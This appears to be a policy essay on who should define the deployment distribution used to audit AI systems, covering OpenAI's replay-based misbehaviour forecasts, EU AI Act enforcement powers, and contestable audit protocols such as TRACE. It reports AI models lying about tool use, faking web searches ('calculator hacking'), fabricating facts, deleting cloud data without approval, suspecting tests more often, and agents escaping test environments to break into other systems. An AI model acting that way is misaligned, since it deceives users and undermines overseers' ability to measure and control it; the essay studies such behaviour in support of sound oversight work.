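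California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. Companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, using thresholds they choose. When they release a model, they must publish its intended uses, a summary of their risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", though they need not involve any. They may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

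SB 53 puts the responsibility argument into law, since the developer sets its own terms and is penalized if it breaks them. But the law is about disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. A description of typical use matters much less for those disasters than for a claim about how often an assistant misleads its users.

### How OpenAI replays its own traffic

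OpenAI's deployment simulation shows what a developer can do with its logs. Williams and colleagues picked random points in recent ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to the user's latest message, and replaced the old model's reply with one from the new model. Graders built on GPT-5 then checked each new reply for 11 kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence, and nine kinds of misalignment, such as lying about the use of tools. The team used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once the model was released, they ran the same graders on its real replies to see how accurate the forecast was.

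If the developer replays a random sample of past conversations, nobody has to specify a mix of tasks, because the sample already contains one. This gives the developer less room to invent a convenient mix, although the developer still chooses which conversations are eligible. The method also mostly avoids the problem of models recognising tests. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

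Replay can also turn up failures that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. In a retrospective study, Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught this before release. That supports the argument from logs, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, and the team already knew about it by the time of the study.

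### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The headline result covers behaviours whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of these cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

These percentages come from the same 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the test set 7. The cases cover three releases and only the nine content categories that both methods covered. Three of the test set's six misses were for extremist content, where every model had a perfect score of zero, so the test set predicted no change and Williams and colleagues counted that as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the test set in 7 out of 10, a difference that could easily be luck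 with so few cases. Across all the tracked categories that changed this much, including those with no Challenging Prompts to compare, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

A tougher baseline is the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The team had predicted that the simulation would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, but overall it did not. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories but did slightly worse on average, using a score that penalises a forecast more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the observed count.

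| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

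The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which an assumption of no change could not do. But it underpredicted calculator hacking 21-fold, forecasting a drop from the old model's rate when the real rate more than tripled. The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. If the team had not tracked fabricated facts, the simulation would have beaten the no-change assumption on average, so the result is weak evidence both for and against the method.

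OpenAI argues that large changes matter most for a release decision. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging, but nobody knows before release which categories will change, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly in categories that changed a lot.

The forecasts in the table did not exist when OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-5.4. They are a revised set, which the team filed on 20 April 2026 after improving the replay system. The team had filed its first set on 6 March, before the model came out, and those forecasts had no statistically significant advantage over either comparison. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so they could not have fitted the revision to them. After seeing the outcomes, the team also found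 and corrected two of its own mistakes that had favoured the simulation.

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the questions are the same, any difference between the replayed rate and the real one comes from the replay system. That system caused most of the largest errors, and with a perfect one, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This helps the developer's case, since the sample of use was a smaller source of error than the replay system. But a 2.5-fold error can still change the result of an audit if the forecast is near the limit. The team also warns that the method may not work after a sudden change in what models can do, because people would then start asking for different things.

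### The sample as a specification

An auditor who treated OpenAI's sample as the specification for all its products would miss much of how people use them. The main study covered only the GPT-5 series' Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, and the exclusions described earlier also limit what it can show.

| Omitted traffic | Why | What the results can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models | OpenAI's privacy policy | Whether these users bring different problems |
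| Temporary chats | Probably privacy | What happens in chats that people don't want to keep |
| Enterprise accounts and the programming interface | Probably the privacy of business customers | How the model behaves inside other companies' products |
| File attachments | Technical limits of the processing system | Mistakes with contracts, spreadsheets or medical records |
| The coding product Codex | Tools are hard to replay, so it has a separate study | Damage during long tasks that change files or run commands |

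Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose these exclusions to improve its results. Most are to be expected of a company that respects its users' choices. But the exclusions weaken the argument from logs, because the better a developer protects privacy, the less of its own traffic it can study. For the refund agent, the retailer may have better records than OpenAI.

The check on the GPT-5.4 forecasts also covered only the period from one to three weeks after release. Each replay produced only one reply, so it could miss problems that build up over a long conversation with the new model. In early experiments, though, replaying several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

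Coding agents need a different kind of replay. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses, with help from a copy of the original code and records of past tool calls. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees. They showed a model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when the simulator had all of this help.

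In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a similar replay of 54,218 internal tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, though the last figure is only loosely comparable because that traffic came from a mix of models. Astra still received fewer flags than Sol when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had voiced such a suspicion, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI cautions that these results are more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring safety outside it, because employees use Codex differently from customers.

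### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average, and none 37% of the time. For a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including a single case.

If an auditor finds no failures in a million randomly chosen replies, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three per million. That is reassuring for rude replies, but a product that sends a billion replies could still produce up to 3,000 failures, which would be far too many if each one helped somebody build a weapon.

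Williams and colleagues suggest that in future versions a developer could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling. This requires some idea of where the failures are, and it can't help if a new feature creates a danger that no old conversation would trigger. Williams and colleagues, like OpenAI, say that developers still need adversarial tests for rare, severe harms.

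### Self-interest and who checks the forecasts

The main objection is that the developer profits if its system passes. Williams and colleagues have a good reply, which is that a developer's forecast of how often its model will misbehave can later turn out to be wrong, whereas an ordinary test score can't because it predicts nothing about real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts about 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that regularly and deliberately lowered such forecasts would build up a record of underestimates.

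This works only if someone makes the comparison, using the same measure before and after release. OpenAI had published forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, but reported in the GPT-5.6 card that its replay system had since changed so much that checking them fairly was "infeasible". It promised to make such checks a priority in future. Its forecast for GPT-5.5 was about 56 replies per 100,000 that might break its harassment policy, more than six times the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet when OpenAI replayed conversations with both models on the new system, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the drop presumably came from the change in measurement.

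The same card does compare a replay of GPT-5.5 with that model's real traffic. The typical error was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misalignment. This comparison tests the replay system, but not whether OpenAI can predict a model's behaviour before releasing it.

A check can also miss a slanted sample if it leaves out the same traffic as the forecast. For example, the assistant that fails in 2% of chats and 12% of agent tasks has an overall failure rate of 6% when agent tasks make up 40% of use. If the developer omits agent tasks from both the forecast and the check, it will predict 2%, observe 2% and appear perfectly accurate.

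At present, mostly only developers can check a forecast, because they hold the logs. Users can report individual failures but can't calculate a failure rate. OpenAI invites outside experts to review its methods, and a reviewer could examine the sampling rules and the graders. To confirm a forecast, the reviewer would also need to have a copy of it from before the release, draw the later sample or watch the developer draw it, and see how much traffic the exclusions remove.

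OpenAI reported its failed prediction, the mistakes that had made its method look better than it was, and an estimate that was off by a factor of 21. A company with worse results could decide not to publish them. SB 53 would penalise it for a false statement about catastrophic risk, but does not require it to forecast everyday misbehaviour or to publish how its forecasts turned out.

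## The case for a public authority defining it

A public authority with the right legal powers can order a company to hand over a bad forecast that the company could otherwise keep to itself. The authority could also ask for test runs that the company left out of its report and for counts of how people use the system. An auditor hired by the company can ask for the same things, but the company can refuse.

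An authority can also make every developer use the same mix of tasks. The assistant in the earlier examples fails in 2% of chats and 12% of agent tasks. Suppose a rival's assistant fails in 4% of chats and 6% of agent tasks. If each company declares its own mix, the first might declare 90% chat and report a failure rate of 3%, while the rival honestly declares an even split and reports 5%. On a common mix of 60% chat and 40% agent tasks, the first assistant fails 6% of the time and the rival only 4.8%. With a common mix, no developer can gain an advantage over an honest competitor by claiming that its users have easier tasks. An industry association could also publish a common mix, but it couldn't force a company to use one that made its product look bad.

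Choosing the test distribution partly means deciding whose problems count. Usage logs can't determine how much weight to give rare users who could come to serious harm, such as people in a mental-health crisis. The people harmed are often not the developer's customers. A job applicant, for example, doesn't choose the tool that ranks her application, but a public authority is accountable to her, if only indirectly, through elected governments and courts. Public bodies already make similar choices when they set the official tests for car emissions and the scenarios for bank stress tests.

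### What the EU can demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. The article doesn't mention a deployment distribution, but whoever runs an evaluation has to choose the tasks and their proportions, so the Commission would in effect define one.

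Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, access can include the programming interface, source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, up to every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, so that the developer doesn't learn the questions. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must take into account any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

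A developer that refuses access risks a fine under Article 101. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates if there is initial evidence of a breach.

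These evaluation powers cover the model but don't clearly extend to usage logs. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing rules mention users' conversations. Some employees can presumably read the logs, but the rule about employee-level access concerns access to the model. The power to request information is more promising. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request the developer's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The Commission could argue that it can't judge whether a developer's tests match expected use without knowing what that use is. That argument is untested. It would be easier to defend if the Commission requested only aggregate figures, such as the share of each task and user group, which reveal much less about individuals.

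The AI Office also oversees only some systems. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that its remit covers general-purpose models, systems built by the same company as their underlying model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for the rest. The Office could therefore test the model behind the retailer's refund agent, while a national authority would be responsible for the agent itself, including its prompt and tools.

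### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq, it asked about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models already on the market. A second set of requests, to more than 30 companies, concerned training data and copyright. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's parallel rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. It is unclear whether model developers could have declined these.

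The companies replied, and in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She adds that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Her account weakens the argument that an authority with legal powers will be well informed, but also the argument that the developer knows best.

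By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far. It had therefore not used its Article 92 powers on either company or fined them.

The Commission is preparing to run its own tests and is building secure environments for them, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has begun testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking abilities. ENISA negotiated access, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), but didn't get it until three months after Anthropic had released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to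 Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The Commission had no enforcement powers for much of that time, so the delay is little evidence of how quickly it could get access now.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers testing before release. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a Commission official argues that it can still apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. This matters for audits because a deployment distribution is most useful before release. An authority that can test a model only once it is on sale will often be checking a decision the developer has already made.

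### Access by agreement in Britain and the United States

British and American institutes have relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 without regulatory powers, so it couldn't make a developer hand over a model. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Developers can refuse such arrangements or set conditions on them.

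Voluntary access can come before release, when EU law is least clear, and developers may share more with a body that can't fine them. But an institute that insists on an unflattering distribution may lose its access. Access to a model also doesn't include access to its users' conversations, so the UK institute's researchers had to gather their own examples of real use for their experiment on making tests more realistic.

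### Who audits in nine other industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, nearly all American. The regimes include those for aircraft safety, radio devices, company accounts, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. For each one, the paper examines who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

Public bodies tended to do more where a few companies dominated the market and where audits were "critical". An audit was critical if the possible harm to outsiders was large, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

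On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies help test advanced AI directly when the tests concern critical risks such as national security, need access to a model's internals or involve sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight could run standard benchmarks. The comparison leaves out audits of finished products, so it doesn't directly apply to the refund agent.

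They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU would need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people gathering evidence on a single threat. To get this figure, they scaled staff numbers from the other industries to the size of the American generative AI industry, which was worth $25 billion in 2024. They call it a "first, simplistic estimate" and acknowledge that an industry's size doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs. The industry has grown since, so the same method would now give a larger number.

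The study shows what governments do but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Nine cases can't show that critical risks caused the public involvement, since history and politics also shaped these regimes. Even if the findings hold, they support public judgement of the evidence more strongly than public control of the specification. In nuclear cybersecurity, the most relevant case for dangerous AI, public bodies judge the audit but everyone helps to develop it. Stein and colleagues expect the same arrangement for AI.

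### Expertise and speed

A public body would have to compete with AI companies for specialists, and the EU does not yet have the capacity it would need. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from several civil-society groups, who point out that the Act's most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and other claims.

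An authority can bring in some of this expertise. The AI Office has a scientific panel, can appoint outside experts and, as Mätzler notes, now has a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. An authority can also learn by doing audits. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation and the life sciences, among other fields, public bodies with continued access to companies' information learned enough to write standard guidelines, and over time could leave more of the auditing to private firms. Much of the knowledge a specification needs is about how nurses, recruiters or shop staff work, and an AI company may not have that knowledge either.

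Official rules are also slow to change. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If an authority had to approve every change in the proportions, its specification could be out of date before it took effect.

The authority can avoid much of this delay by setting the method for calculating the proportions of each kind of use, instead of the proportions themselves. A rule might require developers to use the latest eight weeks of traffic, count tasks instead of sessions and publish the share of traffic they exclude. The proportions would then change with use, without a new rule. A new product feature could still create a kind of use that the rule's categories don't cover, and somebody would have to revise the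 categories.

### One mix for many kinds of use

A common mix makes products comparable, but it can give the wrong answer for a particular customer, as the example of the two assistants at the start of this section shows.

| Share of agent tasks | First assistant's failure rate | Rival's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 4% |
| 25% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 40% (the common mix) | 6% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 7% | 5% |

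The rival does better on the common mix, but a retailer that uses an assistant almost entirely for chat should choose the first product. An official result of 6% would steer the retailer towards the product that is worse for its purposes. The authority could prevent this by publishing results for each kind of task, so that customers can apply their own proportions, or by setting separate mixes for shops, hospitals and schools.

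A public authority could also list user groups that every audit must test separately. In deVadoss's example, a system did well overall but failed 15% of the time in a small group. If the authority required 400 trials from that group alone, with the same limit of 11 failures, the system would have almost no chance of passing. Sampling in proportion to use would take tens of thousands of trials instead.

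But the list of groups can't be very long. A system that fails 2% of the time in a group has an 89% chance of passing that group's test, so a system with that failure rate in each of ten groups would pass all ten tests less than a third of the time. The authority would have to pay for more trials, accept more false alarms or decide which groups matter most.

### Political pressure

A government might want a lenient test for a national champion or a harsh one for foreign companies. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and that formal EU probes could raise tensions further. The EU's implementing rules guard against experts with ties to AI companies but have no comparable protection against pressure from governments.

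The usual remedy for political pressure is for the authority to publish its specification and reasons before it knows any results, so that a late change in a company's favour is easy to see. This works less well when the pressure causes delay, because an authority that never starts an evaluation has no specification to publish. Still, political pressure is intermittent, whereas a developer that writes its own specification always has a financial interest in the result.

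### Dividing the work

Many of these objections apply to an authority that tries to do everything itself. The authority could instead set the rules and decide which user groups must be included. The developer would then report totals from its logs, the retailer would report how its own customers use the agent, and an independent auditor would run the tests. The authority would judge the result, much as public bodies do in nuclear cybersecurity.

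The EU is creating one source of such data. From December 2027, the Act will require certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before they start using it, and to notify the authorities of the results. They must state how often they intend to use the system and which groups it is likely to affect. Uuk reports that the Commission is drafting a template that will become an automated tool. This should make the answers easier to compare. The answers will describe planned use, so someone would still have to compare them with actual use.

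The developer could still slant the totals it supplies. To check them, the authority would need the right to recount a random sample of the logs, and it is unsettled whether Article 91 grants that right. If the authority chooses the wrong user groups, few people have a formal way to object. The European Commission's implementing rules let the developer respond to preliminary findings and see the file. A company that built a product on the model and complained about it gets a hearing only if the Commission plans to close the case. The rules give no such right to a hospital that only uses the product, or to its patients.

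## The case for a specification that others can contest

A specification is contestable when named outside parties may inspect it, challenge it and have it changed. For example, a hospital network with a formal right to object could correct a developer's account of how doctors use an AI system before the audit result is final. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider contestability necessary for a credible audit, along with disclosure of replay coverage and participation by "independent auditors or downstream institutions".

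The case for letting others contest the specification is that no single party knows enough to write it alone. When a hospital uses an AI system, the developer has the logs, the hospital sees what happens to the patients, and an independent auditor knows how to run the tests. The developer and the hospital also have reason to look for mistakes in each other's versions, because the developer gains from a lenient specification and the hospital has to deal with the failures.

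Replay coverage, the share of tests that an auditor reran under realistic conditions, matters to an objector because it may be only 5%. A hospital that knows this can ask whether that 5% included any of its own uses.

### What the proposal leaves open

Vishwarupe and colleagues don't define "contestable" or describe a procedure for objecting, so anyone running such an audit would have to answer several questions first.

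| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Who may object? | Hospitals know how they use the system, but patients bear the harm, and a rival company might object just to cause delay |
| On what grounds? | A challenge to the proportions needs figures on use, while a challenge to an exclusion may need only proof that the excluded use exists |
| Who decides? | If the developer decides, an objection is no more than a comment |
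| By when? | If objections are allowed after the results, each side can argue for whichever specification suits it |
| Who pays? | A hospital that has to pay for its own replay will seldom object |

The question of when to set the specification is the closest to being answered. An auditor who tests a claim about a limit must state the limit in advance, so that nobody can move it once the results are in. The specification should be stated in advance for the same reason.

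The word "or" in their condition on participation also matters, because an audit could satisfy the condition with an independent auditor and no hospital, even though the auditor may know little about hospitals. They write that whether outsiders take part is a question of "institutional design and political will". That is reasonable in a paper about measurement, but it leaves the hardest part of the proposal to others.

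### How TRACE examines a specification

TRACE, short for Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation, is an audit protocol. Suppose a developer sells an assistant that answers doctors' questions about medicines, and claims that the assistant misses a dangerous drug interaction in at most 5% of answers.

The auditor first copies the claim word for word, then records what counts as a failure, which model version the claim covers, where doctors will use the model, and whether the claim concerns a possibility, a rate or a limit. This record stays with the audit. It would also give a hospital an early chance to object, since "doctors' questions" could mean questions from a family doctor or from an intensive-care ward.

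Next the auditor collects samples of test contexts and deployment contexts, and asks people to sort them without being told which are which. If people sort them well, the two sets differ in ways that people can see, and the auditor lists the features that identified the tests. If they do no better than chance, the auditor has less reason to think the two sets differ, although a model may detect differences that people miss. Another AI model also sorts the samples as a further check.

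This exercise shows whether the deployment samples differ from the tests, but not whether they resemble the questions in a real hospital. An auditor could extend it by asking the hospital's doctors to try to tell the samples from real questions. Even that would not catch wrong proportions, because raters judge one sample at a time, and every question in a badly weighted mix can look genuine.

When use varies, TRACE calls for several candidate deployment distributions, so the auditor can check whether the measured gap between tests and use depends on one disputable choice. A hospital could add its own candidate to these, though in the protocol as written the auditor constructs them all.

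The auditor then replays the tasks on the same model version under deployment conditions, removing suspicious cues one at a time. If removing exam-style wording changes the result enough to affect the claim, the auditor reports that cue as relevant. This could settle some disputes. For example, a developer might argue that its assistant did badly under the hospital's specification only because the hospital's records have an unusual format. The auditor could test this by rerunning the cases in an ordinary format.

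TRACE ends with a restricted claim, narrowed to fit the evidence, or leaves the claim undetermined if the auditor can't construct a defensible deployment distribution. Vishwarupe and colleagues don't say who judges whether a distribution is defensible. In practice the auditor would, unless an outside party had a right to appeal.

### When two specifications disagree

The following figures are hypothetical. The assistant misses a dangerous interaction in 1% of answers about patients who take one or two medicines, and in 11% of answers about patients who take many. The developer assumes in its specification that 20% of questions concern patients on many medicines. In the hospital network's records, the share is 60%.

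Developer's specification: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%

Hospital network's specification: 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 11% = 7%

The limit is 5%, so the claim holds under the specification that gives 3% and fails under the one that gives 7%. With 1,000 replayed questions for each kind of patient, the 95% margins of error would be about 0.6 points on the 3% and 1.2 points on the 7%, too small to change either result. The disagreement is therefore about how the system will be used, and more testing would not resolve it.

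The auditor can report both figures and the patient mix each one belongs to, but can't claim that the assistant stays within 5% in hospitals generally. Because the auditor tested the two kinds of patient separately, the report can also state that the claim holds wherever patients on many medicines account for no more than 40% of questions (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11% = 5%). A hospital can check its own share against that limit. This assumes that the 11% carries over from one hospital to another, which it might not if one of them treats much sicker patients.

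A regulator may still need a single answer. TRACE has no rule for choosing between candidates that give different answers, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome.

| Rule of decision | Figure compared with the 5% limit | Outcome | How somebody could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest specification | 7% | Fails | An objector proposes an extreme mix, up to 11% if every patient takes many medicines |
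| Simple average | 5% | Passes, exactly at the limit | The developer adds another lenient specification, which lowers the average to 4.3% |
| Average weighted by use, with nine questions under the developer's mix for each one from the hospital network | 3.4% | Passes | The developer gains more users with easy questions, and the hospital's result counts for less |
| Report both | 3% and 7% | Passes for the developer's mix, fails for the hospital network's | The developer advertises only the 3% |

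Averaging seems the worst of these, because the hospital network would have a 7% failure rate whatever the average was. Reporting both serves buyers best. A regulator could act on that report by approving the assistant for general use, but not for hospitals until it does better on complicated cases. That works only if the developer can control who uses the product. For a model that anyone can download, the strictest rule is safer where failures could kill people, but then somebody has to reject specifications that don't describe any real hospital.

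### A public register of claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose a claim registry. Each safety claim in a system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) would get its own identifier. Its registry entry would link the claim to the behaviour measured, the scoring method, the test and deployment distributions, the kinds of evidence the auditor had, and the wording that survived the audit. Later auditors could then change an entry without rewriting the whole system card.

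A hospital could look up the claim about the medicines assistant in the registry and find that the 5% limit holds only up to a certain share of complicated patients. It could also check whether the audit covered the model version it is about to install. The registry would also list unaudited claims, which would make it harder for a developer to submit only its safest claims for audit and let readers assume the others had passed. A developer could still leave an awkward claim out of the system card. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that the registry only partly addresses selective auditing.

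They suggest that safety institutes in several countries maintain the registry together. The entries they describe have no place for objections. Audits would be easier to contest if the entries also included the specifications that outsiders proposed and the reasons for rejecting them. A hospital in another country with similar patients could then find both.

### Auditors with access to confidential information

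A right to object is of little use if the objector can't see what the developer knows. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) concentrate on this problem in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims through "deep, secure access to non-public information", which could include a model's internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff.

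They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach Level 2 soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

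An auditor who takes the developer's proportions on trust can give only a low level of assurance about a failure rate, however many tests they run. If the auditor had the right to check those proportions against a random sample of the logs, they could give a higher level. In the medicines example, a report could state that the 20% figure for complicated patients came from the developer and that nobody had checked it.

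TRACE starts from one claim about one behaviour, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, because a harmless-looking model can still be dangerous in a badly run company. This wider scope also makes it harder for a developer to leave its riskiest uses out of the audit. But it leaves less time for any one use, and a hospital may care far more about the mix of patients than about the developer's governance.

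They favour having the auditor write the tests and set the metrics and criteria, instead of "simply validating companies' preselected approaches". The company would get a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. This would let only the company under audit contest the auditor's work. A hospital that thinks the auditor has misunderstood what it does would need a similar right.

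They also want findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. An audit of the medicines assistant might lapse if the developer changed the model, or if the share of complicated patients rose above 40%. Some of the paper's many contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models and could gain work from its recommendations. (Contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.)

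### What new laws and pledges let auditors decide

Several American states and companies have recently given outside auditors a formal role. Few of these arrangements deal with the specification directly.

| Arrangement | Must a developer have an audit? | Who decides what the auditor tests? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Auditors propose their own metrics and methods when they apply for state recognition |
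| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors who check compliance with state law must register | Auditors, following recognised industry standards where these exist |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year for large developers of the most advanced models | Largely the developer, because the auditor checks whether it follows its own protocols |
| White House accord | No, it is a voluntary commitment | No set method; the companies meet to agree on standards |
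| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No, it is the company's pledge | Evaluators it has worked with before, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No, it is the company's pledge | OpenAI and the assessor agree on the scope before testing |

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law, signed in September 2026, instead has a state agency recognise "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing among applicants.

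Outsiders have some influence on those criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must consult, "as appropriate", groups that may include consumer organisations and companies that deploy AI. This could let hospitals influence the general rules, but it gives them no right to challenge the specification in a particular audit. The law also doesn't require any developer to have an audit, though developers have some reason to get one because a court may consider it as relevant evidence if somebody sues over harm.

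From January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register before they audit the controls that state law requires for an AI system, according to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor's report must state the scope of the audit, anything within that scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in access. An auditor who couldn't check the developer's usage figures would probably have to say so. The auditor must give the report to the audited company, but neither has to publish it. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, but choosing an unrealistic mix of patients in good faith would hardly count as misconduct.

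Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, describes it as the first state AI law to require independent audits of compliance. Another law firm, Akerman, says the auditors determine whether developers are "actually adhering to their stated protocols". If a developer's protocol promised tests on a mix with 20% complicated patients, an auditor could confirm that the developer had used that mix. The auditor's task does not seem to include judging whether 20% was the right share. Such an audit would be valuable for catching a developer that broke its promises, but the developer would still write the specification.

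Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, committing to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards, which could produce a common deployment distribution. They would then write it jointly, and would have little reason to include uses in which they all do badly.

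### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. This could matter more for a deployment distribution than any of the new laws, because such an evaluator might be able to see how people use the system and check the proportions in the developer's distribution against the logs.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators use this access to try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a test of the finished model comes too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while a company is still using the model internally. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest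 in the outcome. But the point about timing also applies to specifications, since a description of use that begins at public release would leave out everything the model did before then.

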